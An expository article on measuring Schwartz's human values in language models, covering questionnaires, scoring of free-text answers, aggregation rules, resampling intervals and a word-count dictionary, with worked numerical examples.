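# Measuring Schwartz values in the free text of language models

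## Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaires that measure them

Schwartz values are ten broad goals, such as power, tradition and the welfare of others, that psychologists use to describe what matters to a person. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out the theory in 1992. It was the most common model of values in the literature search for *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, with 34 articles compared with 10 for moral foundations, a rival model.

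Researchers now apply the same ten values to large language models. Usually they give the model a questionnaire written for people and treat its ratings as a value profile, with one score per value. Others let the model write freely, as it would when a user asks for advice, and score the text for the values it expresses. These researchers still use the questionnaire's categories and much of its arithmetic, and they often check their results against it.

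### Ten goals in a circle

*Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Schwartz derives them from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of dealing with other people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the social demands, because people interact smoothly and groups last only if members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

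| Higher-order group | Value | The goal in a phrase | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | thinking and choosing for oneself | thought, action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | same as before |
| On the border | Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | same as before |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | personal success by society's standards | same as before |
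| Self-enhancement | Power | status, and control over people and resources | dominance, resources |
| Conservation | Security | safety and stability for self and society | personal, societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | rules, interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | same as before |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | caring, dependability |
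| Self-transcendence | Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | concern, tolerance, nature |

The last column comes from a 2012 paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* divided six of the ten values into narrower ones and added two more, for a total of 19. The additions are humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things), which lies between conservation and self-transcendence, and face (protecting one's public image), which lies between conservation and self-enhancement.

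Schwartz holds that values shade into one another like colours on a colour wheel, so neither ten nor 19 is a count of separate things in the mind. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, adds that researchers may divide the circle into as many or as few categories as they find useful. Some values are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Benevolence and conformity both lead to cooperative behaviour, but a benevolent person has made the other's welfare a goal of their own, while a conforming person wants to avoid trouble. Tradition and conformity both put the self second, tradition to inherited customs and conformity to parents, teachers or bosses. A questionnaire item can state the motive, but a piece of writing about someone who helps a neighbour may leave it out.

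The ten values form a circle (the value circle, or circumplex) in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, and back to power. Neighbouring values are compatible because a person can pursue both in the same action. For example, achievement sits next to power because someone who seeks success usually gains authority too. Values on opposite sides conflict. Chasing novelty often undermines old customs, and pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others who need it.

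The circular structure lets researchers make a testable prediction: if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should decline steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, who rated how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism and negatively with conformity and tradition. He also cites support for the circle in samples from 67 nations. It is less certain that the ten values cover everything, and Schwartz grants that nobody can settle this definitively. The best evidence that they do comes from 18 countries, where researchers added items they thought the survey had missed. The added items correlated with the existing values as expected and produced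 no new value.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, asked people to rate 57 abstract terms, such as "equality", as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people who had little schooling. In 2001 he and his colleagues published the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which replaces these terms with short descriptions of people. Respondents rate how much each person is like them. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* quotes a portrait for self-direction that begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." The questionnaire never uses the word "value", which suits people who have never put their own values into words.

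The six answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The lowest two express dissimilarity, and the other four express increasing similarity, starting at 3 with "a little like me". Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain that the scale needs finer distinctions on the favourable side because of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good, since most people think it proper to find values important.

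The PVQ-40 measures the ten values with 40 items. The PVQ-21, the short form used in the European Social Survey, has two items for each value and three for universalism. The PVQ-RR has 57 items, three for each of the 19 refined values. Each of its items is a single sentence, whereas items in the older versions often contain two. This avoids the problem of respondents agreeing with only one half of an item. Researchers can also regroup the PVQ-RR items into the ten original values, though Schwartz and Cieciuch's version of this regrouping leaves out humility and face.

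Sources disagree on how well the short form, the PVQ-21, separates the ten values. Schwartz reports that all ten could be distinguished in 79% of 71 PVQ-21 samples, compared with 44% of 97 samples for the longer PVQ-40. Schwartz and Cieciuch, citing earlier work, say the PVQ-21 distinguishes only seven. Part of the gap probably arises because, as Schwartz notes, the PVQ-21 samples all had more than 1,000 respondents and came from relatively developed countries, both of which tend to sharpen the distinctions.

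GESIS, a German institute that documents survey instruments, numbers the PVQ-21 answers in the opposite direction to the PVQ-RR, with 1 for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all". Anyone comparing such data with PVQ-RR scores has to subtract each PVQ-21 rating from 7 first, or a person's highest priority will appear as their lowest.

### Centring

The score for a value starts as the mean of its items. Researchers then usually centre it, which means subtracting the respondent's mean rating over the whole questionnaire:

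centred score = mean rating on the value's items − mean rating on all items

Suppose a respondent averages 3.7 over all items and 4.7 on benevolence. The centred score is 4.7 − 3.7 = +1.0. Now take a second respondent who marks everything one point higher, with a mean of 4.7 overall and 5.7 on benevolence. The result is again +1.0. Centring treats the extra point as a habit of using the scale and keeps only the priorities. (The trick has a limit, since a person who already marks 6 on some items has no room to go higher.)

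Schwartz centres scores because people act on trade-offs between values, so a value's importance relative to the others should predict behaviour. A negative score therefore means that the value matters less to the respondent than their other values do, not that they reject it. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, which cover 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the median group mean was 0.79 for the caring form of benevolence and −1.40 for the dominance form of power. A score of +1.0 is high by this standard, though individual scores vary more than group averages.

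Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, question whether the discarded mean is noise. The usual argument is that it reflects acquiescence, a tendency to agree with an item whatever its content. They reply that someone who rates every value low may care less about guiding principles, and that this "value-guidedness" could be related to well-being. Centring also changes results. In a meta-analysis they cite, power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.25 with raw ratings and −0.57 with centred ones. Both figures can be right, because raw ratings measure how much power matters to a person and centred ratings measure how much it matters compared with the person's other values.

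The case for centring looks stronger for language models, because a high mean rating is harder to interpret as devotion to principle. But centring removes only a shift that affects all items equally. If a model rates benevolence higher and power lower because that looks good, the centred profile will still contain the full bias.

### Reliability, validity and rank agreement

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. For questionnaires the usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items for a value rise and fall together across respondents and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If all items vary to the same extent, alpha depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r:

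alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If items correlate at 0.4 on average, two items give an alpha of 0.57, three give 0.67 and six give 0.80, so a short scale can have a low alpha even when its items are decent. The averages for the ten values in Schwartz and Cieciuch's comparison follow the same pattern: 0.57 for the PVQ-21, 0.64 for the PVQ-40 and 0.76 for the PVQ-RR. Some values are hard to measure reliably even with the longest version. Humility, for example, reached the modest threshold of 0.60 in only 4 of the 49 groups.

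A questionnaire can be reliable without measuring what it claims to measure. The degree to which it does so is called construct validity, and researchers judge it partly by whether the scores relate to one another as the theory predicts. For Schwartz's values, they check whether the scores reproduce the value circle. They compute the correlation between every pair of values, then use multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which values that rise and fall together lie close to each other. With all 49 groups pooled, Schwartz and Cieciuch's map put the 19 values in exactly the theorised order. When the groups were analysed separately, three of them (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly departed from the overall pattern on one of its two dimensions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, later found that the PVQ-RR measured the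 19 values and the four groups consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants.

Another kind of evidence is agreement with a different measure of the same thing. If free text and the PVQ both capture how much respondents value security, those who score high on one should also score high on the other. This agreement is persuasive only when the two measures do not share flaws.

Researchers who compare whole profiles often use Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rankings. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical. Without ties, the formula is

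rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of values. Take two profiles of ten values that match except that two neighbours in the ranking have changed places. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and rho is 0.99. If instead the top and the bottom value have changed places and the other eight agree perfectly, the sum is 81 + 81 = 162 and rho drops to 0.02. With so few values, one or two large disagreements can decide the result. Centring, on the other hand, has no effect on rho at all, because it subtracts the same number from every score in a profile and leaves the order alone.

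### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, closely following the procedure used with people. Their basic prompt asked how much each described person "is like you", from 1 to 6, and told the model not to explain its reasoning. They asked all 57 items in one session, so its earlier answers stayed in the model's context. They ran each prompt 300 times, averaged the three items for each value, centred the scores and compared the resulting ranking of values with the human ranking from the 49 groups.

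Many combinations of model and prompt reached a rho above 0.8, but GPT-4 with the basic prompt did not. It ranked obedience to rules first, while people rank it 16th, and it ranked the caring form of benevolence 18th, while people rank it first. By the formula above, those two differences alone would lower rho from 1 to 0.55.

The circle was a harder test. Rozen and colleagues laid each model's map over the human map and added up the squared distances between matching values, so that 0 would mean a perfect fit. The basic prompt gave sums between 0.42 and 0.92. When they told the model to answer as a person to whom one particular value is important, and varied that value from run to run, the sums fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. Rozen and colleagues take this as a sign that models implicitly understand how human values relate to each other. That seems fair, but the result concerns how well a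 model plays a person with a stated priority. The default answers, which are what most people mean by "the model's values", fitted badly. They also varied very little from run to run, which is a problem for statistics that depend on variation. For one model at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness), some values had no variance at all, so their correlations with other values were undefined.

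When a questionnaire prompt addresses a model as "you", it is unclear what the word refers to. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by telling Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that their creators had given them a certain personality style, and asking how well each PVQ-RR statement reflected it. They ran the questionnaire ten times per model and reported good reliability. All four models put more weight on universalism and self-direction than the human sample did, and less on achievement, power and security. The models readily give ratings in response to this prompt, but they are answering a different question from the one people answer, and may be guessing at what a company intended. Small scoring choices also differ between studies. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues count face under self-enhancement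 and humility under conservation, while Schwartz and Cieciuch assign face to conservation and humility to self-transcendence, so the four group scores may not be comparable across the two papers.

Questionnaires are still the standard tool, and the studies that use them have grown much larger. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) queried 106 models 150,000 times each with items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They converted the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values and compared them with those of about 95,000 people. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, and the models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have value systems of their own. But the models could also cluster tightly because they share habits of answering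 surveys, and more queries of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations.

Researchers who work with text still use the questionnaire as a reference point. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, then had a language model predict their PVQ-RR answers from the conversations. Once the researchers grouped the values, the predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, although the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

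Researchers have tried measuring values in models' free text because of three complaints about questionnaires. Models sometimes refuse to rate an item, or reply that a program has no values, which leaves no rating to average. They may also show acquiescence, giving portraits high ratings regardless of what they describe. Their ratings can also change with the answer format, such as the order or labels of the options, even when the item's content stays the same.

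## The steps of a free-text measurement, from prompt to value profile

Every free-text measurement has five steps. The researcher chooses prompts, collects the model's answers, divides the answers into units, scores each unit for the ten values, and combines the scores into a value profile. Methods differ most visibly in the scoring, which can be done by a dictionary, a trained classifier or another language model. But the choice of prompts and the rule for combining scores can also change which value ranks highest.

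### From an answer to scores

Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a steady government job and open a restaurant, and the model answers in two sentences. One recommends saving six months of living costs first, and the other predicts that the person will regret it if they never try. If the unit of scoring is the whole answer, the scorer reads one text that concerns both security and self-direction, but if the unit is the sentence, it reads one text about security and another about self-direction.

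For each unit, the scorer reports presence (whether the text concerns a value), direction (whether it supports or opposes the value), or both. Scorers that report both often combine them into one signed number, from −1 for clear opposition to +1 for clear support.

Researchers also have to decide how the model generates its answers. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, tested 17 models with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one). This makes the answers reproducible, but repeating a question gives no new information, so only different prompts can show how stable a profile is.

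The size of the text unit affects how often a classifier detects a value. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected free answers to 5,144 situations from 35 model configurations and scored them all with the same classifier. At least one value reached a score of 0.5 in 62.9% of answers when they scored each answer whole, but in only 29.9% when they scored the sentences separately and averaged the results. Averaging dilutes a value that appears in only one place. If one sentence out of four scores 0.9 for security and the others score 0.1, the mean is 0.3. The two methods mostly agreed on the order of the values within an answer, so the unit matters less for a ranking than for any rule with a fixed threshold.

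### What different prompts can reveal

The most direct prompt asks a model to elaborate on a named value. The answers show what the model associates with the value, which helps check whether it understands the concept. They are poor evidence of the model's priorities, because any competent model asked to elaborate on tradition will write about customs, religion and ancestors. A high score for tradition then mostly measures how well the model follows instructions. Values that the prompt did not name are more informative, because the model raised them without being asked, as when its essays on power keep returning to fairness and the welfare of others.

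Questions written to draw out values describe a situation instead of asking about a value directly. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write five for each value. Their instructions warned that direct questions can produce generic or overly favourable answers, and asked for questions that involve a trade-off and make the model justify its choice. One question for self-direction puts the model on a team whose plan differs from its own vision, and asks whether it would follow its own path or conform. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar procedure, but GPT-4o also rewords the finished questions to keep them neutral. Even when a question doesn't name its target value, the situation determines which values compete. Almost any answer to the team question will touch on self-direction and conformity, so only whether the answer supports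 or opposes each value is informative about the model, and the mere presence of those values reveals little.

Real user queries are closer to what models handle in practice. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) took its queries from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, but had models rate ready-made responses instead of writing their own. Many real requests, however, hardly involve values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. A researcher can filter for requests that involve values, as Han and colleagues did to arrive at 104 queries, but the filtered set no longer represents ordinary use.

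Dilemmas, by contrast, put a conflict into every prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired values from different higher-order groups of the value circle and had a language model write first-person scenarios in which the two conflict. The resulting 1,501 scenarios end with an open request for advice. Many other dilemma sets force a choice. According to *GYROval* (2026), AIRiskDilemmas accepts only "Action 1" or "Action 2" as an answer and uses the choices to rank 16 value classes. Chetvergov and colleagues adapted 3,000 of those dilemmas for free text by rewording the closing question neutrally to ask what should be done and why. A forced choice gives a cleaner ranking, but a free answer can propose a compromise or raise a consideration that neither option contains.

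The choice of prompts strongly affects the profile. In the free answers that Chetvergov and colleagues studied, benevolence ranked highest on the queries from *Value Portrait*, security on AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, and conformity on DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday decisions. They conclude that a profile partly describes the choice of scenarios, and I see no other way to read their results.

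Conformity scores differ even more strikingly between studies. Ye and colleagues found negative conformity scores for all 17 of their models, from −0.65 to −0.11. Chetvergov and colleagues scored support and opposition with the same trained model, and conformity averaged +0.81 in the answers where it appeared. The prompts are a plausible reason, since a model is likely to defend independence when asked about following one's own path and rules when given a story about someone tempted to break the law. But they may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies also tested different models and extracted opinions with different tools.

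### Mentioning a value and supporting it

Some values appear in an answer because the topic requires them. Advice about inheriting a family farm will mention tradition whether the model recommends keeping the farm or selling it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), a study of models as scorers, explicitly distinguishes the value a situation expresses, which the model has to name, from the value the model itself prefers.

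A presence score counts a value whether the text endorses it or rejects it. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares morals that GPT-4o and people wrote for stories, and reports each value as a percentage of morals. GPT-4o's morals expressed Schwartz values more often than the human ones. They over-represented values that were already common among people, such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. These percentages describe which values the morals are about. On presence alone, a moral that warns against the hunger for power counts towards power as much as one that celebrates it.

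Scoring whether an answer supports or opposes a value fixes part of this. The scoring prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a scale from "strongly opposes" through "neutral" to "strongly aligns", and tells the scorer to consider intent, actions and attitudes as well as phrases like "I value". To check their own scorers, Chetvergov and colleagues gave human annotators four labels: absent, supported, opposed, and mentioned without a clear direction. The fourth label is useful for topics like the farm, where an answer may discuss tradition at length without taking a side.

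It also helps to score the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model mark each of the 19 refined values as central to a query (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). They use these labels to personalise responses, but a researcher could use them to separate the values an answer adds from those the user had already raised. A simpler control is to give several models identical prompts, so that differences between their scores come from the models or from chance. This gives only a relative result. It can show that one model supports tradition more than another, but not how much either would support it on other topics.

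### Three rules for combining the scores

Suppose a model has answered ten prompts and each answer counts as one unit. Security is relevant in four answers, with signed scores of +0.9, +0.8, −0.7 and +0.6. Tradition is relevant in one, with +0.9. There are three common-sense ways to combine these:

| Rule | Security | Tradition | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: share of answers where the value is relevant | 4/10 = 40% | 1/10 = 10% | Security |
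| Mean over relevant answers | 1.6/4 = 0.40 | 0.9/1 = 0.90 | Tradition |
| Mean over all answers | 1.6/10 = 0.16 | 0.9/10 = 0.09 | Security |

The third row is the product of the first two (0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09), so it mixes how often a value comes up with how firmly the model supports it.

The right rule depends on the question. Presence describes what the model talks about. The mean over relevant answers describes the model's stance when a value comes up, which is closest to what people usually mean by supporting a value. But it can be based on very few answers. If tradition came up in one more answer, with a score of −0.5, its mean would drop from 0.90 to 0.20. The mean over all answers is more stable, but it makes a value look unimportant when the prompts gave the model few occasions to express it.

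The same thing happens in real data. These are some of Chetvergov and colleagues' averages over 34 configurations:

| Value | Share of answers where found | Mean direction where found | Mean over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 28% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Achievement | 21% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Benevolence | 16% | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Power | 7% | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Universalism | 5% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

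Among the ten values, universalism ranks last by presence, first by direction, and ninth by the mean over all answers. Spearman's rho between the presence and direction rankings is −0.08, so one is almost no help in predicting the other. A profile should therefore report both presence and direction, along with the number of answers behind each mean.

A model's score for a value can rest on few statements. Ye and colleagues' stability analysis covers 19,910 pairs, each matching a perception (a short statement of opinion extracted from an answer) with a relevant value. Achievement accounts for 7,188 of these pairs and power for 201, or about 12 per model. Power scores range from −0.59 to +0.45 across models, while achievement scores all lie between 0.87 and 0.97. Some of the spread in power may be real, but with so few statements per model, much of it could be noise.

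### Missing is not zero

On a signed scale, zero means that support and opposition balance, which a missing score does not show. When an extracted statement is irrelevant to a value, or its direction is unclear, Ye and colleagues call the value "unmeasured" and leave it out of the average rather than counting it as zero.

A value can lack a score for two reasons. If the scorer found nothing about the value in an answer, that answer counts in the denominator for presence but not in the mean direction. If the model refused or returned an empty text, or the scorer's output was unreadable, the answer counts in neither. Suppose two of the ten answers above were refusals. Security would then be present in four of eight usable answers, or 50%, and its mean over all usable answers would rise from 0.16 to 0.20, while its mean over relevant answers would stay at 0.40. Coverage (the share of responses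 that yield a usable score) would be 80%. Readers need that figure too, because models may refuse exactly the prompts on which their values would show most clearly.

A zero can also be a failure of the scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues' main scorer gave 46.9% of free answers a profile of exact zeros, although nearly every configuration had produced text for every prompt. They inspected eight all-zero answers in which another classifier found a strong value, and all eight contained an explicit statement about values. They had picked these answers for the disagreement, so the result doesn't give an error rate. Because an all-zero profile can occur even when an answer plainly states a value, they treat such profiles as missing. They would claim that free answers share a profile with ratings only if coverage reached 80% in each of their four sets of prompts, and no configuration met that condition.

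Researchers may fill gaps with zeros because later calculations often need a number in every cell. Ye and colleagues did this when they used value scores to predict how safe a model is. They rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1 and set missing ones to 0. Vicuna-7B had given no usable answers to the PVQ-40, so under this rule the questionnaire comparison treats it as if it had scored at the midpoint on all ten values.

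### Correcting for length

Longer answers tend to contain more expressions of every value. Dividing a word count by the total number of words in the answer corrects for this and gives a rate, such as two security words per hundred.

Longer answers tend to get higher presence scores, even if the priorities behind them are the same. If each sentence has a 10% chance of mentioning tradition, a three-sentence answer mentions it 27% of the time and a ten-sentence answer 65% of the time. Researchers can ask for answers of similar length, or report the share of sentences that mention a value instead of the share of answers.

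Averaging over all statements, as Ye and colleagues do, gives more weight to answers that contain more statements. Suppose one answer contains a single statement about security, scored +0.8, and another contains nine, each scored −0.2. Averaging all ten statements gives −0.10. Averaging within each answer first, and then across the two answers, gives +0.30. The second method gives every prompt the same weight, and seems the better default when the prompts are meant to be a balanced set. For the same reason, Chetvergov and colleagues weight their four sets of prompts equally. Otherwise the 3,000 AIRiskDilemmas would outweigh the 104 queries from *Value Portrait*.

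### Intervals by resampling prompts

Even a profile from a thousand prompts would have come out somewhat differently with other prompts of the same kind. Researchers usually estimate this variation with the bootstrap. From a set of N prompts, the researcher draws N at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all, and keeps the whole answer to each drawn prompt. The researcher then recomputes the profile, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results for each value. Chetvergov and colleagues repeat it 10,000 times.

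It would be a mistake to draw individual sentences instead, because sentences from one answer are not independent. Once a model has decided to recommend caution, most of what follows will recommend caution as well. With 50 prompts and eight sentences per answer there are 400 sentences, but if scores within an answer correlate at 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 89 independent ones:

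400 / (1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 89

An interval based on 400 independent sentences would be less than half as wide as it should be.

The bootstrap gives an unreliable interval for a value that rarely appears. In the worked example, only one answer concerns tradition. About 35% of the resamples leave it out and so give no mean direction for tradition, while every other resample gives exactly 0.90. The interval therefore has no width, which makes the least certain number in the profile look like the most certain. Requiring a minimum number of relevant answers per value guards against this.

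To compare two values, or two models that answered the same prompts, researchers should compute the difference within each resample, because a hard prompt may shift both scores in the same direction. The interval only covers new prompts of the same kind. When Chetvergov and colleagues moved from AI risks to everyday decisions, conformity replaced security, a change that could not have been predicted from the interval.

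## Counting value words with a dictionary

The simplest scorer is a value dictionary, which lists words grouped by value. A program scores a text on each value by counting how many words from that value's list appear in it. The method needs no training, gives the same text the same score every time, and lets anyone check which words produced a result.

Dictionary counting depends on the assumption that people refer more often to the values they consider important, whether favourably or unfavourably. Someone preoccupied with security should write both "safe" and "dangerous" more often than other people do. The counts are therefore designed to measure how often a text refers to a value, regardless of whether the references are favourable.

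The assumption is more plausible for a diary than for a model's answer, because a diarist chooses what to write about, while a model usually gets its topic from the user.

### Building the Personal Values Dictionary

Bardi, Calogero and Mullen published an early value dictionary in 2008, with three words for each of the ten values. A short text can easily contain none of these 30 words. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much longer list.

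The candidate words came from an existing map of value terms and synonyms, the wording of Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts sorted each word into one of the ten values or discarded it, which left 2,570 words. No word could belong to two values, because shared words would have made the lists correlate automatically. A drawback of this rule is that "protect", for example, counts towards universalism but never towards security.

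The researchers then checked which words people use together. They took half of each of four collections of text (fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays) and ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items that rise and fall together. They kept a word if it grouped with others on its list in at least two of the four collections. The final dictionary has 1,068 words, ranging from 85 words for security to 140 for self-direction.

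For validation they used the other halves, some newer fiction and the Facebook updates of 141,408 people. Altogether the texts contain 526 million words by 182,197 authors, but at most about 2,100 of these authors had also filled in a values questionnaire.

### Reliability and agreement with questionnaires

Ponizovskiy and colleagues report an average internal consistency (alpha) of 0.94, ranging from 0.80 to 0.99. These figures are far higher than the PVQ's, but the lists are also far longer. By the formula for alpha, a list of 107 words (the average length) reaches 0.94 when its words correlate at only about 0.13. Long texts also contain more of every kind of word, so words appear together for reasons unrelated to values.

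Stability over time is a harder test. For 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, raw word counts from the two years correlated at 0.52 on average. After the researchers adjusted for text length and each person's total use of value words, the average fell to 0.32. Tradition was the most stable value, at 0.63, and power was the least stable, at 0.16.

To check the dictionary scores against people's self-reports, researchers compared them with scores on the Schwartz Value Survey, the PVQ's predecessor, after centring both sets. One group of participants had written essays about their values and their past week, and the other had shared Facebook posts.

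| Value | Correlation in essays | Correlation in Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Seven of the ten correlations were statistically significant in the essays and six in the Facebook posts. Even the highest, 0.31, means that word counts account for only about a tenth of the differences in people's ratings. The correlations for power, security and conformity were not significant in either group. On Facebook, people who used more conformity words rated self-direction higher (0.17). Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that social desirability is part of the reason for the weak results, since people who want power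 may avoid saying so in public.

The abstract reports agreement of 0.1 to 0.4. The upper end comes from comparing each person's whole profile, which gave an average of 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. Much of that agreement arises because most people share roughly the same priorities. Without the shared part, the figures were 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. An earlier study, in which people who knew someone well filled in a questionnaire about them, found agreement of 0.80 and 0.66.

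Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, tested the same dictionary against the 57-item PVQ. Three groups of New Zealand students wrote different kinds of stories:

| Writing task | People | Average words written | Mean correlation with the PVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive experience and a great challenge | 106 | 490 | 0.07 |
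| Seven central memories | 152 | 1,999 | 0.12 |
| Stories about four ambiguous pictures | 150 | 304 | 0.01 |

About 5% to 6% of the words matched the dictionary. The first group averaged 7.6 benevolence words per person but only half a word for tradition, so a single word could completely change someone's tradition score. The task also affected which values ranked highest. Achievement was among the top three values in all three sets of stories but in none of the three sets of ratings. Fischer and colleagues point out that stories about overcoming obstacles naturally involve success.

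The picture task is the closest of the three to what a model does, because someone else supplied the topic. It also gave the weakest agreement, perhaps partly because the picture stories were the shortest. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect the dictionary to work well on models' answers.

### The dictionary applied to ChatGPT

*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023) applied the dictionary to answers from gpt-3.5-turbo. That model is several generations old, so the findings are outdated, but the design is still worth understanding because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse.

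Each prompt consisted of "Elaborate on:" and one PVQ-RR item, such as that it is important to someone to form their views independently. The researchers ran each of the 57 items five times, which gave 285 answers of up to 300 tokens. They then did the same with short definitions of the 19 refined values and with only the values' names, for 95 answers each. After removing opening sentences such as "As an AI language model", they counted the dictionary words without adjusting for length. The dictionary has no word lists for humility and face, so the results cover the other 17 refined values.

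A prompt counted as a hit if the largest count came from the list for the prompted value. The items produced 17 hits out of 17, the definitions 16 and the names 14. With the definitions, the caring form of benevolence scored highest on universalism. With the names, stimulation scored highest on self-direction, the concern-for-others form of universalism scored highest on benevolence, and the interpersonal form of conformity scored highest on universalism. Two of the three misses with the names went to a neighbouring value on the circle.

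The researchers also calculated concept validity, the share of matched words that come from the prompted value's list. Answers to the three tradition items contained 578 dictionary words, of which 208 were tradition words, giving a score of 208/578 = 0.36. If matches fell evenly across the ten lists, the score would be 0.10. The average scores were 0.417 for items, 0.414 for definitions and 0.426 for names. The lowest score was 0.22, for interpersonal conformity, and the highest was 0.58, for the name of the dominance form of power. Words for the prompted value therefore appeared much more often than an even spread would produce, although on average more than half of the value words belonged to the other nine values.

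With the items as prompts, words for universalism (1,385), self-direction (1,285) and benevolence (1,095) were the most frequent, and words for tradition (322), hedonism (471) and stimulation (665) were the least frequent. The same three values were also least frequent when the prompts were definitions or names, and universalism was most frequent with all three kinds of prompt. Fischer and colleagues found little explicit bias overall, with perhaps a slight liberal lean towards universalism and self-direction.

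Part of this ranking comes from the questionnaire. Universalism has nine of the 57 items, self-direction and benevolence have six each, and tradition, hedonism and stimulation have three each. A model that wrote equally faithfully about every item would produce more universalism words because it received more universalism prompts.

The word counts only partly reproduced the value circle. The researchers mapped the values from these counts and compared the map with the theoretical one using Tucker's phi, a similarity measure on which 0.85 is the usual minimum. The whole map scored between 0.92 and 0.93. Its first dimension scored between 0.83 and 0.92, but the second scored only 0.41 with items, 0.43 with definitions and 0.53 with names. Universalism appeared beside conformity and security, and self-direction and hedonism swapped places.

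The dictionary is probably partly responsible for this. The student stories that Fischer and colleagues had collected showed a similar pattern, with overall similarity between 0.84 and 0.88 but much weaker fits on the separate dimensions. The dictionary's list for universalism also includes "society" and "social", which writers need to discuss order and obedience as well as equality.

These results don't show which values the model prefers, because a prompt to elaborate on a value mostly tests how well the model follows instructions. A model could score a hit whether it favoured tradition or disliked it. Some hits may only repeat the prompt, since "security" and "power" were among the most frequent words when the prompts were value names. The study establishes that a value in the prompt carries over into the text the model writes, which is useful for someone who wants a model to draft a mission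 statement about that value.

### Scoring a short answer by hand

Suppose the person who is thinking of leaving a government job to open a restaurant gets this invented reply:

> You could recover from any danger here. Your father sees a threat everywhere, but you don't have to share his caution. You can earn the money again, but you will get few opportunities like this. You should quit and open the restaurant.

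The published examples of dictionary words put "danger", "threat" and "caution" under security, "money" under power and "opportunities" under stimulation. Counting only these five gives the following scores. (The full dictionary might match a few more words.)

| Value | Words found | Per 100 words (40 in the text) | Share of value words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 7.5 | 60% |
| Power | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |
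| Stimulation | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Self-direction | 0 | 0 | 0% |

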